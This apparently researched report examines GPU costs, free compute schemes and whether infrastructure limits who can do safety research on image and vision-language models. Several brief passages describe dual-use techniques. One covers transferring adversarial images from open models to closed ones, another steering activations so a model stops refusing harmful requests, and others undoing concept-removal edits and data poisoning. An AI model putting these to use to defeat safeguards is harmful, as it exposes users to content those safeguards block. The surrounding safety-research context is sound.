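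Older GPUs can be cheaper still. In August, AWS charged $17.71 an hour for a reserved node with eight 80 GB A100s. Running the whole project on it would take about 15 days and cost roughly $6,400. Getting the lower price depends on finding a node, and AWS offered them in only two regions.

### Queues, deadlines and grants

Researchers with a university cluster have to wait for GPUs instead. One survey respondent reported waits of up to two or three days, and another said waits were much longer before deadlines. AI researchers often submit to the same few conferences, so many of them want the cluster in the same weeks, and it can be full then even if it has plenty of free time over the year.

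Large jobs wait longest because they need many GPUs to be free at the same time. Suppose each of the eight GPUs in a node is busy 80% of the time, independently of the others. At a random moment, there is an 83% chance that at least one is free, but only about one chance in 390,000 that all eight are. Scheduling software therefore holds back GPUs as they become free until it has enough, which lets the large job eventually start but leaves some GPUs idle in the meantime.

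Time limits multiply the delay. Under a 24-hour limit, part (b) needs four jobs. If each job waits three days in the queue, the group spends 12 days waiting for three days of computing.

Universities generally charge overhead on US federal grant spending for services such as cloud computing, but not for equipment above a certain price. With a 50% overhead rate, the $9,200 reservation would use $13,800 of the grant, whereas a server would cost only its purchase price. Some universities waive overhead on cloud bills, so the group should check its university's policy before writing a budget.

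As with disks, rental prices can rise before the grant money arrives. In an example on AWS's pricing page, a reserved H100 node costs $31.46 an hour in March 2025. A group that based its budget on that price could afford about a third fewer hours in October 2026. A reservation must also be paid in full in advance, which is difficult if the university's purchasing office takes weeks to approve the payment.

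### Universities in Australia and India

Australia's two national supercomputing centres told a parliamentary inquiry in 2026 that demand for research computing was about three times the available capacity. In Information Age's *Australia's top supercomputer may see 'closure' if not replaced*, Andrew Rohl, who directs one of the centres, said it had 120 next-generation GPUs. He compared this with 1,500 at a new centre in Singapore and 8,500 that South Korea had bought for research.

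Both centres were asking for money, so they had reason to stress the shortage. Still, the price increases affect them much as they affect small groups. The other centre's supercomputer, Setonix, has support until 2028. The centre's chief executive said a replacement would cost four to five times as much as Setonix did, and the government hadn't confirmed any funding.

In May 2026, the Australian government announced A$323.8 million for research infrastructure, but supercomputing has to share that with fields such as climate modelling and coastal monitoring (Australian Academy of Science's *Supercomputing investment welcomed but long-term certainty for research infrastructure needed*). The academy warns in *Australia must leverage the benefits of the AI boom* that the main funding programme has no certain future beyond 2028. Academics are turning to private facilities that may not suit their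 work, according to Times Higher Education's *Access to supercomputers under more pressure as AI boosts demand* (2026).

Indian universities have responded by sharing computing equipment. In November 2026, Mint reported that RV University in Bengaluru was considering sharing its equipment with its neighbours. Cochin University of Science and Technology already rents time on its 24 A100s to researchers from other institutions. At full speed, the example project would occupy all 24 for about 39 hours. At Manipal Institute of Technology in Bengaluru, students and researchers share eight GPUs, so the project could prevent everyone else from using them for days.

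India's government offers GPUs at subsidised rates, but universities told Mint that they need more predictable access for long projects. Ram Kumar Kakani, vice-chancellor of RV University, said academics had received only a very small share of the subsidies. He suggested that every grant from the national research foundation should include a set number of GPU-hours. This would protect researchers from price rises between applying for a grant and running the experiment. They would still need eight connected GPUs to be free when they needed them.

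## Free compute and remote access for researchers

Reserving eight H100s for the example project would cost about $9,200. Governments, charities and companies run schemes that could provide this compute for free, but most accept only people with a particular employer, country or funder.

| Scheme | What it grants | Who can apply | How long access lasts | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Research Resource, Gateway route | Up to 10,000 GPU-hours | People employed by eligible UK organisations | Three months | NVIDIA or AMD |
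| UK AI Research Resource, Rapid Access route | Up to 20,000 GPU-hours | Small and medium-sized UK organisations developing AI products | Three months | NVIDIA or AMD |
| US National AI Research Resource | Computing time, data, models and training | US researchers and educators | Depends on the award | A mix from public and private providers |
| Center for AI Safety cluster | GPU time with no set cap | Schmidt Sciences AI safety grantees, as of September 2025 | Four or eight months, renewable | 256 NVIDIA A100s |
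| Company credits for AI models | Prepaid use of the company's models | Varies, often academics | Usually a year, where stated | The company's own |
| National Deep Inference Fabric | Experiments inside hosted open-weight models | Researchers who register | No fixed term | Shared GPUs |

### 10,000 GPU-hours in the UK

The AI Research Resource (AIRR) is a British government programme that gives researchers and companies time on supercomputers. Under its Gateway route, described in UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, each successful project gets up to 10,000 GPU-hours. UKRI, the national research funder, awards computing time only, with no money for salaries or other costs. On a node with eight GPUs, the award lasts:

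10,000 ÷ 8 ÷ 24 ≈ 52 days

The example project needs about 930 GPU-hours on A100s, so the award would cover it ten times over. Isambard-AI, the scheme's NVIDIA machine in Bristol, has GPUs of the same generation as the H100. The project would probably take about 465 GPU-hours there, or 1,400 with the earlier allowance for failed runs and extra tests.

That leaves 8,600 hours, and each encoder in part (c) takes about 100 to train. The group could train dozens more from different random starting values to test whether the filter's effect is larger than the ordinary variation between runs. A group paying commercial prices would probably train each version once.

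The three-month limit is more restrictive than the number of hours. To use all 10,000 hours, a group has to keep between four and five GPUs running continuously. UKRI won't defer the start date after making an award. A project that has used more than 90% of its hours can request another 50%, but only if it has enough time left to use them.

Applications go through a light review by one member of the delivery team. The reviewer considers whether the use of AI is new, what the project will produce and how it supports government priorities. Safety isn't a separate criterion, but UKRI's sample topics include algorithms that resist adversarial attacks.

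UKRI makes awards every two weeks and expects successful applicants to wait about a month for access. It sorts applications into three tiers and serves the top tier first, giving priority to newcomers and choosing partly at random when there isn't enough compute for everyone. A good application can therefore fail by chance, and the group must then resubmit it.

Larger projects currently have fewer options. In June 2026, the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* described an Innovator route with 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours over six months, but applications had closed in January. By November, the UK government's *AI Research Resource* page listed only the Gateway and Rapid Access routes. Training Stable Diffusion 1 took about 150,000 A100-hours, according to its developers, so an experiment on that scale would need about as much compute as the largest Innovator award offered.

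### What the UK evaluation found

The consultancy London Economics evaluated AIRR's set-up and first period of operation for the government. Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*, reports that 43 universities ran 414 projects and that capacity was enough to meet demand during the period studied. Since then, the government has allocated time to start-ups through its Sovereign AI fund, and the evaluators saw early signs that limited capacity was holding back use.

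Most users surveyed said the benefits outweighed the effort of getting access, and about two-fifths said access had led to new innovations, products or services. Because these answers come from people who got access, they are poor evidence about researchers who failed to get an award or never applied.

Demand has been strong. Isambard-AI supported about 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in its first year, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*, and its director said use had exceeded expectations. That count isn't directly comparable with the 414, which covers universities only.

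There is little evidence on safety research. The tender notice for the evaluation, BidStats' *Monitoring and Evaluation of the AI Research Resource*, listed "safer AI" among the outcomes to examine, but the benefits in Salmon's account are mostly products, skills and partnerships. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* mentions one clear case, a study of data poisoning by the government's AI Security Institute with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. But the UK government has promised the institute dedicated access, so this study doesn't show how easily a small university group can get compute time.

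Salmon also covers a forecast by another consultancy, Technopolis, which expects annual UK demand for compute to grow roughly thirtyfold, from 33–40 billion H100-hours to 1.1 trillion by 2031. But the government plans to make AIRR only twenty times larger by 2030.

The forecast's starting point looks doubtful. Even 33 billion hours a year would keep nearly four million H100s running nonstop. Technopolis also estimates that national programmes meet about 15% of current demand. That would mean they supply at least five billion hours a year, but Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips can supply at most 48 million. Perhaps the 15% is a share of users rather than hours. Either way, the forecast is weak evidence about how scarce AIRR time will become.

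### The US resource and its operations centre

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in January 2024, connects researchers with computing, data and models from federal agencies, universities and more than 25 private partners. The National Science Foundation, which leads it, reports over 800 supported research projects. In *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, Bruch (2026) reports that the pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, or some 360 a year nationwide.

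On 1 September 2026, the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that it would run a permanent operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. NSF is paying $35 million over five years for coordination, a single national portal, training and user support. This should make existing resources easier to find and use but won't by itself add many GPUs.

NAIRR's stated goals include interpretability, security and trust in AI, so the example project is a reasonable fit. NSF also plans to connect NAIRR with a programme of state and regional computing hubs, which could help colleges without their own cluster.

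### A cluster for safety research

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, offers researchers free use of a cluster of 256 A100 GPUs for work on machine learning safety. The researchers it has supported include Rohit Gandikota and David Bau, who developed ways to erase concepts from image generators.

In September 2025, CAIS was accepting new outside applications only from researchers with AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. Under CAIS's published cluster rules, approved projects have no limit on GPUs or GPU-hours. Access lasts until one of the next two review points, which are four months apart, and a project can apply for an extension.

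Each job must finish within 48 hours unless staff agree to a longer limit. On eight A100s, the fine-tuning in part (b) takes about nine hours and each encoder in part (c) about 25, so each would fit in one job. On a single GPU, an encoder would take more than eight days and have to be split into at least five jobs. The scheduler gives lower priority to jobs that need many GPUs, and CAIS warns that reserving GPUs may be impossible before conference deadlines.

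CAIS excludes work that improves a model's general abilities, including work that makes a model safer only by making it more capable. The encoders in part (c) should qualify because their purpose is to test a filter, but the group would have to explain this in its proposal.

Other safety funders usually give money, which a group can spend on rented GPUs if its budget includes them. Some also provide compute directly. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project offered AWS cloud credits alongside grants when it launched in 2025.

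### Credits from companies

OpenAI and Anthropic have programmes that give outside researchers credits for using their models. The group could spend these on a vision-language model that judges the 50,000 pictures from part (a), or on testing the outputs of a closed model. The credits don't include access to the company's GPUs or to activations, so they can't support the rest of the project.

Cloud credits are more useful here because they pay for machines. Google Cloud and AWS offer them for research, and Stanford distributes Google Cloud credits through a grant programme. A group that wins credits still needs a quota and an available machine, and it can use up the credits on storage and egress fees as well as GPUs.

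In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) compared the public terms of ten programmes in September 2026, including NAIRR, two university schemes and several from AI companies. Five accepted only certain types of institution. Six didn't state how long access lasts, which makes it hard for a group to plan a project around an award.

### Independent researchers and students abroad

An independent researcher can't lead a project through the Gateway route, although UKRI says it serves "academia, commercial and individual research". The lead's contract with an eligible organisation must outlast the project, and every team member needs an official work email address. Someone without an employer would have to find a partner who has one.

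Compute from CAIS is no easier to get without a Schmidt Sciences grant, although the head of an approved project can initially add up to four collaborators. Some companies offer credits with no institutional requirement. An independent researcher who qualifies only for those credits can test outputs but would have to rent GPUs for everything else.

Students outside the UK usually can't use the UK scheme because projects must take place in the UK. Even doctoral students in the UK may need a supervisor to lead a Gateway application, since many have no employment contract. NAIRR serves the US research and education community. The CAIS cluster is less tied to one country and has supported academics in Zurich, Tübingen, Cambridge and South Korea, so a student whose supervisor has the right grant could use it from another country.

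### Uploading the data and getting it out again

Free GPU time doesn't always come with enough storage. Isambard's *Storage spaces* says that files are not backed up and are generally kept only until the project ends. On Isambard 3, a separate machine in Bristol, each project gets 20 TiB of shared space and 5 TiB of scratch space for temporary files, according to the University of Exeter RSE's lesson for users, *Login checkpoint and first commands*.

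If Isambard-AI has similar limits, the example project will fit within them because it needs less than 8 TB in total, but the full 240 TB LAION-5B dataset would not.

Files in scratch space also disappear after 60 days without access, according to the lesson. A group that uploads its images on the first day and spends two months on parts (a) and (b) could lose the images before starting part (c).

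On a 100-megabit connection, uploading the project's images would take almost four days. Even at ten times that speed, uploading all of LAION-5B would take about a quarter of the Gateway period. The group should finish downloading, checking and packing its images before it applies. If the operator allows it, the group could instead run img2dataset on the supercomputer and skip the upload, but this would put unchecked images from the web on another university's machine.

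### Legally sensitive images

A grant of computing time doesn't make it lawful to possess an image, whether generated or downloaded. UK law, for example, prohibits possessing realistic computer-generated images of child sexual abuse. Part (b) should therefore target something lawful, such as gore, and the group should finish its hash checks for part (c) before uploading anything.

Many lawful pictures are still sensitive because they show faces, homes or identity documents. Isambard's *Data processing terms* cover personal data that the operator handles on the user's behalf. Under UK data-protection law, the user's university would normally remain responsible for having a lawful reason to use the data.

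The other schemes handle this differently:

- NAIRR's 2024 pilot included a separate strand, NAIRR Secure, for research that needs extra privacy and security.
- CAIS approves each project in advance, so an applicant can raise the issue in the proposal. Its published rules have no specific procedure for sensitive images.
- Credits for closed models come with the company's usage policy. A researcher who sends thousands of harmful prompts without permission may lose the account.

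### Code written for NVIDIA GPUs

Gateway applicants choose between Isambard-AI and Zenith, a machine in Cambridge with AMD chips. Zenith replaced Dawn in the scheme on 15 October 2026. Dawn launched with Intel chips in 2023 (ITPro, *Dawn, one of the UK’s most powerful supercomputers*), so a group that adapted its code for Dawn now has to adapt it again.

Ordinary PyTorch code usually needs few changes to run on AMD GPUs, because PyTorch has a version for them. Programs are harder to move if they depend on NVIDIA's own software, such as the DALI image loader, or on code hand-written for NVIDIA GPUs. These include some 4-bit quantisation tools, so the tests of 4-bit copies in part (b) may need extra work.

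AMD's chips can also make the project easier. The government announced MI355X chips for the Cambridge expansion, and Zenith probably uses them. Each has 288 GB of memory, so one GPU can hold all 192 GB of training state for part (b) with room for activations.

Isambard-AI can cause a smaller version of the same problem. Its chips combine an NVIDIA GPU with an Arm processor, whereas most university servers have Intel or AMD processors. PyTorch runs on both, but the group may have to rebuild less common image-decoding software. The group should train both encoders on the same type of machine, whichever it chooses, because differences in rounding could otherwise be mistaken for the effect of the filter.

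### Experiments on a model that stays elsewhere

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), led by Northeastern University with NSF funding, keeps open-weight models loaded on shared GPUs and lets outsiders experiment inside them. Researchers use it through NNsight, a free Python library:

1. The researcher writes code using an outline of the model that lists its layers but contains no parameters. The code might read the output of layer 20, add a feature's direction to it and save the model's answer.
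2. NNsight sends these instructions and the prompt to the server.
3. The server runs the model and reads or changes the activations at the chosen layers.
4. It sends back only the values that the researcher asked to save.

Researchers with remote access need only a laptop, even when the model is far too large for their university's hardware. For example, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) has hosted Llama 3.1 405B, a language model whose parameters take up 810 GB at 16-bit precision, more than eight 80 GB GPUs can hold.

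Doing some of the analysis on the server also greatly reduces data transfer. If the group in part (a) only wanted to know how active one feature was, the server could multiply the activations by that feature's direction and return one number per token. For one layer and one step, the server would then send 0.4 GB for 50,000 pictures instead of 1.3 TB.

However, the group probably couldn't run part (a) this way, because NDIF has mainly hosted language models. NNsight also works with image generators such as Stable Diffusion, but researchers usually have to supply their own GPU for these, as with the Prisma toolkit. NDIF's selection of models changes, so anyone studying vision-language models should check the current list before ruling it out.

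Many people share each hosted model, so a change to its activations lasts only for one request and nobody can retrain the shared copy. That rules out the full fine-tuning in part (b), and part (c) creates new models that no service could already be hosting. Training a large sparse autoencoder is also impractical, because the researcher would have to download all the activations or occupy a shared model for hours. NDIF is better suited to quick tests, such as whether adding a particular direction to a model's activations makes it stop refusing harmful requests. It can't give researchers access to the internals of a closed model, because it needs the parameters to run the model.

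### Winning an award without permission to use it

Lavinda describes a further obstacle, which the paper calls the authorisation gap. A researcher may get access from a company or public programme but still need their university's permission to use it for the intended work.

The paper's main example comes from Lavinda's own experience. An AI company awarded Lavinda's research team a workspace with 25 seats. The university's policy told staff to contact the IT department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one. Lavinda asked whether students could use the workspace under supervision, with only public or unrestricted data. The system created a ticket, but the university made no decision and requested no documents in the next 18 days, and it still hadn't replied when the paper came out.

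One case at one university can't show how common this is. Lavinda also looked for hidden institutional requirements in the ten programmes and found only three, contrary to the study's original hypothesis. In eight or nine of the ten, the public terms didn't make clear that a researcher could use the award without further action by the institution. That figure is uncertain because it includes unclear cases and because the two AI-assisted rounds of coding agreed on only five of the ten programmes.

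The same problem could arise with a supercomputer. Users of Isambard must accept its *Access terms* on behalf of their institution and confirm that they have the authority to do so. A postdoctoral researcher may not have that authority, and a project with sensitive images may also need approval from an ethics committee and a data-protection officer.

An 18-day delay would use up a fifth of the Gateway period. Project counts such as the UK's 414 and NSF's 800 don't measure such delays, so Lavinda wants programmes to publish how many award holders start work and how long they take to start. For the example project, the safest order is to get the university's approvals, then prepare the images, then apply for the GPU-hours.

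## Does infrastructure decide who does safety research?

A three-person group could run the whole example project on one node with eight H100s in about eight days, for about $9,200 if it has to pay. That already counts against the claim that infrastructure decides who can do safety research on image models. But the example project is small by the standards of commercial developers, and the claim may still hold for larger experiments. The argument for it has four premises:

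1. Researchers can answer some safety questions only on large image or multimodal models.
2. Answering those questions takes infrastructure that small groups lack.
3. Companies and rich institutions hold most of that infrastructure.
4. Smaller models, shared artefacts (such as released models and code) and remote access don't close the gap.

All four premises could be true and the conclusion could still be false, because each premise may hold for different research questions. For example, if the questions that need a large model are mostly about closed commercial systems, outsiders can't study them because they lack access to the models, and even a free supercomputer wouldn't change that.

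### Memorisation in small and large generators

*Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* compares image generators with 3 million to 201 million parameters, all trained on small sets of tiny photographs. The larger models produced better pictures but began memorising their training data earlier.

Researchers may not need a large model to study memorisation. If it changes with model size in a regular way, they can use a series of small models to predict what a larger one will do. In *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training*, Pai, Stančević and colleagues (2026) tested this with 192 generators. They used four model sizes, from 6.7 million to 83 million parameters, and 12 training-set sizes, and for each combination they trained four models on different random samples of ImageNet.

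They measured what they call model information, which is how much one generated picture reveals about the model that produced it:

model information = I(Φ; X̂)

Here Φ is the trained model, X̂ is a picture it generates, and I is the mutual information between them. A single picture gives little information about which model generated it if all the models produce similar pictures, but it can identify the model if each one copies its own training set.

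Pai and colleagues fitted a formula to the three smaller model sizes and used it to predict results for the largest. They trained the largest model on 250,000 images, more than in any run used to fit the formula. Model information came within 7% of the prediction, and a standard measure of image quality came within 15%. As predicted, none of the generated images counted as a copy.

The result is good evidence that small models can reveal general trends, but the difference in size between the study's models and commercial generators is much larger than the range the study covered. The study's biggest model had about 12 times as many parameters as its smallest, while the 12-billion-parameter model in the example project has 145 times as many as the study's biggest.

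The test for copying also misses copies of images that appear more than once in the training set. It counts a generated picture as a copy only if the nearest training image is less than a third as far away as the second nearest, and two identical images are equally far away. Stable Diffusion is known to copy such repeated images.

Some patterns seen in one small experiment don't appear in another. In the tiny-photograph experiments, the generated pictures became less like the real ones partway through training, then improved. The researchers didn't see this in similar experiments on ImageNet. They also had trouble finding a setup that produced both reasonable pictures and memorisation within an affordable training budget. Because memorisation starts later with more data, a group that wants to observe it usually has to shrink the dataset as well as the model.

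Researchers can use small models to study how memorisation generally works, but not to find out which private photographs a particular commercial generator reproduces. Finding this out for an open-weight model such as Flux 1 means running the generator many times, but that takes far less hardware than training it.

### Attacks on vision-language models

Making a vision-language model larger doesn't seem to protect it from adversarial images, which are pictures with small changes designed to mislead a model. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes a 2024 study of several open models, including LLaVA, in which neither a larger language model nor a higher image resolution made them more robust.

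*Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) notes that large models remain vulnerable to attack, despite early hopes that scale would solve the problem. It cites attacks from 2024 that transferred to the GPT-4, Claude and Gemini models of the time. Because transferable attacks work on models other than the one used to create them, a group can sometimes develop an attack on a small open model and then try it on a closed one.

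Defences seem to depend more on scale. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, 2026) compared image encoders in vision-language models and found that the most important factor for robustness was large-scale adversarial pretraining on images and text together. Adversarial training repeatedly searches for changes to an image that would fool the model, then trains the model to resist them. Because of that search, each step takes several times as much computation as a step of ordinary training.

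Not every group has to pay for this pretraining. Malik used an encoder already pretrained this way, and the resulting models produced much less toxic text under attack. Malik also developed a quick test that predicts, before the full model is trained, which encoders will make a vision-language model more robust. A small group could therefore test and reuse a robust encoder, but would struggle to create one from scratch.

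### Removing concepts from newer generators

The case for studying larger models is stronger in concept removal, where methods developed on Stable Diffusion often fail on Flux. *GEM* (2026) leaves two popular methods out of its comparison because they, or the available code for them, didn't work on Flux or Stable Diffusion 3. *Erased but Not Forgotten* (2025) reports results for two methods that do run on Flux. After removal, Flux's images for 931 prompts still had 275 and 245 detections of exposed body parts, compared with 197 and 83 for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

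Stable Diffusion 1.4 has been the most widely used model in concept-removal studies, according to *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026). Much of what researchers know about concept removal may therefore not apply to the generators people now download.

Model size may have little to do with this. Fan and colleagues explain that many older methods edit the cross-attention layers, where Stable Diffusion combines the prompt with the picture. Flux has no separate cross-attention layers. Its text encoder also represents whole sentences and outputs about 18 times as many numbers as Stable Diffusion's. If a method targets one word, the rest of the sentence can still convey the concept.

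These comparisons change both the size and the design of the model. To separate their effects, researchers would need a small generator with the same design as Flux. If removal also failed on the small model, they could do much of their development work on it and use the full model only for a final check.

One method already works on both designs. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) edits only the CLIP text encoder, which Flux and Stable Diffusion both use. The edited encoder worked in Flux without further training and gave results competitive with methods that need fine-tuning. Another method that edits the text encoder performed poorly on Flux, so a method that works on the smaller Stable Diffusion may not work on the larger Flux. Users of an open-weight model can also undo edits to its text encoder, including this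 one.

### Training a generator for about $2,500

Some groups avoid large pretrained models by training their own. For *SolidMark* (2025), a study of how to measure memorisation, the researchers trained the denoising network of Stable Diffusion 2.1 from scratch on 200,000 images from LAION-5B. This took four H100s four days and ten hours:

4 GPUs × 106 hours = 424 GPU-hours

That would cost about $2,500 at AWS's October price for short reservations. The computing involved is less than 1% of what went into the original Stable Diffusion 1 models, even after allowing for the faster GPUs.

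The researchers repeated some images between 10 and 2,000 times in the training set, so they knew which ones the model was most likely to memorise. They couldn't have done that with a commercial generator, because they don't control its training data. For questions about cause and effect, a cheap model with known data can be better evidence than an expensive one whose data is unknown.

A model trained on 200,000 images learns much less than one trained on billions. For example, it may not be able to combine two harmless ideas into a harmful picture. Creţu and colleagues could accept this limit because their filtering test needed only recognisable pictures. Other groups have no equally cheap way to test whether a filter would still work on a much more capable generator.

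### Could safety researchers stick to language models?

Some interpretability researchers doubt that work on images is urgent. They argue that interpretability hasn't yet proved clearly useful in any kind of model, so the main task is to show that it can be. They think researchers could do this on language models and check later whether images cause additional problems, since they see no particular reason why a method that succeeded on text would fail on images. They accept some research on image models but object to calling it crucial.

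One reply is that the most advanced systems already handle images, so a text-only method would leave part of the system unexamined. Another is that some discoveries may be easier to make in image models and could then help with language models. There are several reasons to think so:

- An image generator can be much smaller than a language model that does something comparably impressive.
- The right output is sometimes known exactly. An autoencoder, for example, should return the picture it received, but nobody knows the ideal probability for each possible next word in a sentence.
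- People have fewer ready-made names for the parts of a picture than for the parts of language. This forces researchers to deal with concepts they didn't expect.

The argument that image models are small supports research on them but weakens the infrastructure argument, because smaller models take less hardware to study. It was truer when Stable Diffusion was the usual subject. Flux is larger than the language model that Koriagin and colleagues used for their main autoencoder experiments.

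Evidence on whether findings transfer is mixed. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* reports the same link between dataset size and the start of memorisation in image and text diffusion models, including a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion. By contrast, sparse autoencoders worked poorly on Flux until Shabalin and colleagues rescaled the activations. This only adjusted the existing method, which fits the sceptics' view fairly well.

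Their objection applies to developing methods, not to testing a particular system. For example, researchers can only find out whether a generator still produces gore after fine-tuning by testing that generator. The need for such tests is the strongest support for the premise that some questions require large image models, although many such tests need only enough hardware to run the model.

### Published research runs on about four GPUs

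Full-scale training provides the best evidence that small groups lack the necessary infrastructure. Stable Diffusion 1 took 150,000 A100-hours to train, which would be more than two years on eight A100s. Even with well-tuned software, a group that wants to train such a model twice, with and without certain images, needs hundreds of GPUs.

Most published research needs far less. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined 5,889 papers on foundation models (large models that people adapt to many tasks) accepted by eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. The papers typically used four GPUs, the same number that a typical respondent to Khandelwal and colleagues' survey could use. The average was 46 because a few projects used very large clusters.

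Work on newer image generators can run on equally modest hardware. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) presents a training-free way to remove concepts from Flux, and the researchers ran all their experiments on consumer RTX 4090 cards. As with an external filter, users can easily switch off this safeguard. The study shows that a group can test one kind of safeguard on consumer hardware, but not that the group could carry out the full fine-tuning in part (b).

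The four GPUs used in papers may match the four in laboratories for a less encouraging reason, which is that researchers choose experiments that fit their hardware and publish those. A version of an experiment that needs less computing power can also give a different answer. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which memorisation during low-rank fine-tuning increased with the size of the added parameter matrices. This supports the concern that a low-rank model may copy less than a fully fine-tuned one.

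The most direct evidence against the premise is a 2022 survey of AI researchers in the US, reported in *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024). The survey received 410 complete and 123 partial responses. About two-thirds of those who completed it worked in universities.

| Question | Talent | Data | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very or extremely important to your most significant project? | 90% | 51% | 52% |
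| First priority if your budget doubled? | 52% | About 20% | About 20% |

Respondents also said they had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute. Still, 76% had at least sometimes revised a project in the previous two years because they didn't have enough compute. Those who used the most compute were the most worried about getting more in future.

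The survey probably reflects ordinary AI research better than work on large generators. Only 151 respondents worked in computer vision, and they answered before the release of Flux and the GPU price rises of 2026. Gelles and colleagues drew on a list of about 31,000 researchers. If they invited everyone on it, less than 2% replied.

### Who has the largest machines

Companies train most large models. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) analysed 650 notable machine-learning models, focusing on the quarter that used the most compute compared with other models of the same period. Academic groups produced about 65% of these in the early 2010s, but only about 10% in the early 2020s. In 2022, teams with only industry researchers produced around 81%.

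The difference was especially large for language models and image generators, where models from outside industry were rare and much smaller. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, companies working alone produced 16 and universities working alone produced one.

Besiroglu and colleagues also examined the hardware used for 2,333 papers from NeurIPS 2021, a leading AI conference. Teams with industry members reported hardware five times as powerful as that of academic teams, and about 30% of industry teams had better hardware than the best-equipped academics.

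Computing use also differs widely among universities. Allen and Taufer (2026) report in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* that researchers at R1 universities, the most research-intensive group in the US, made up about 71% of users of the national computing resources between 2014 and 2023 and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. These universities also employ a large share of the country's researchers, so the figures don't show how many people elsewhere wanted access and couldn't get it.

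Spending figures suggest the gap is growing. According to Allen and Taufer, annual research spending at the 90th percentile of US computing departments rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million between 2024 and 2025, while spending at the 10th and 25th percentiles barely increased. The survey behind these figures covers only departments that award doctorates, so it leaves out smaller colleges.

One could object that companies use their largest machines to build products, not to compete with university researchers. Gelles and colleagues found no significant difference between academics and industry researchers in the GPU-hours used for their most compute-intensive projects. But GPU-hours don't measure how powerful each GPU is, so the two groups could have equal totals despite the fivefold hardware gap at NeurIPS.

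Besiroglu and colleagues mention another reason for the difference, which is that academics study a wider range of topics, many of which don't need much compute. Academics' declining share of large models may partly reflect choice. For image generators, though, it is hard to dispute that large-scale training is concentrated in companies.

### Does more compute lead to better-known papers?

Hao and colleagues found that papers with more computing power behind them received more citations, as you might expect if infrastructure decides who can contribute. The link was stronger for total computing speed than for the number of GPUs.

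They also report a link between hardware and paper acceptance, but the evidence for it is weak. Only one of the eight conferences, ICLR, publishes its rejected papers. Those papers used less hardware on average, but the distributions for accepted and rejected papers were very similar. Better-equipped groups may also have more experienced authors and belong to better-known institutions, which could explain the link.

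Authors rarely report their hardware in full. Only about one in six papers gave the number of GPUs. When Hao and colleagues compared 140 papers with their authors' accounts, 46% of the authors said they had used more GPUs than the paper stated, and 15% said fewer. Some of the extra GPUs were probably used for experiments that didn't appear in the final paper.

An August 2026 study found a weaker connection between hardware and influence. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, examined 13,921 papers from three language-processing conferences. They measured hardware as follows:

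GPU capability = number of GPUs × peak speed of each GPU

Among papers published between 2020 and 2023, the 20% with the most powerful hardware accounted for 84% to 90% of all GPU capability each year, but only 27% to 32% of the citations and 20% to 33% of the awards. If a paper described several setups, only the largest was counted.

Each tenfold increase in GPU capability was associated with a citation ranking about 3.5 percentile points higher among papers on the same topic from the same year. Adding GPU capability to the statistical model increased the share of variation in citations it explained by less than half a percentage point.

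The typical computing capability in 2025 was 1,248 trillion operations per second, the peak speed of four A100 GPUs. This measure does not include how long the GPUs ran, so a paper that used eight for an hour counts the same as one that used eight for a month. Only 38.5% of the papers gave both the GPU model and the number of GPUs.

### How all four studies can be right

These studies appear to conflict partly because they measure different groups and outcomes.

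| Study | What it covers | Main finding | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 650 notable models and hardware in 2,333 papers | Companies train most of the largest models | Whether other researchers need such large machines |
| Gelles and colleagues | More than 500 US researchers in 2022 | Talent and data limit projects more often than compute | People who never entered the field or had left it |
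| Hao and colleagues | 5,889 accepted papers, 86% of the wider sample on language | Papers with more computing power receive more citations | Rejected papers from seven of the eight conferences |
| Chen and colleagues | 13,921 papers on language processing | Hardware explains little of the difference in citations | Papers that don't report hardware, and unpublished work |

Most researchers don't train large models, so they can manage with four GPUs even while a few companies train nearly all the largest models. The survey by Gelles and colleagues includes both groups, which is why the average respondent cared more about talent than compute, while the heaviest compute users worried about compute.

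Access to hardware can also determine whether an experiment happens without affecting how many people cite it. Suppose 100 groups each have an idea that needs eight GPUs, but only 40 can get them. If the 40 resulting papers vary in influence for other reasons, a study of those papers will find no link between hardware and citations, even though a lack of hardware stopped the other 60 projects.

None of the four studies measures safety researchers who work on image models. Hao and colleagues come closest, with a category for security research that includes privacy and resistance to attacks. Papers in that category used somewhat less hardware than others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only 5.7% of the papers in their sample were about computer vision. Applying any of these results to image-model safety therefore requires an untested assumption.

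### What free GPUs would not fix

The final premise is that existing ways around the hardware problem aren't enough. Testing it requires knowing what each group lacks, because many projects that seem to need more GPUs also have another problem.

| What the group lacks | Example | Would free GPU-hours solve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Training a full-scale generator with and without certain images | Yes, if the award is large enough |
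| Engineering skill | Making an older removal method work on Flux | No |
| Model access | Recording activations inside a closed generator | No |
| Legal permission | Testing with images that are illegal to possess | No |

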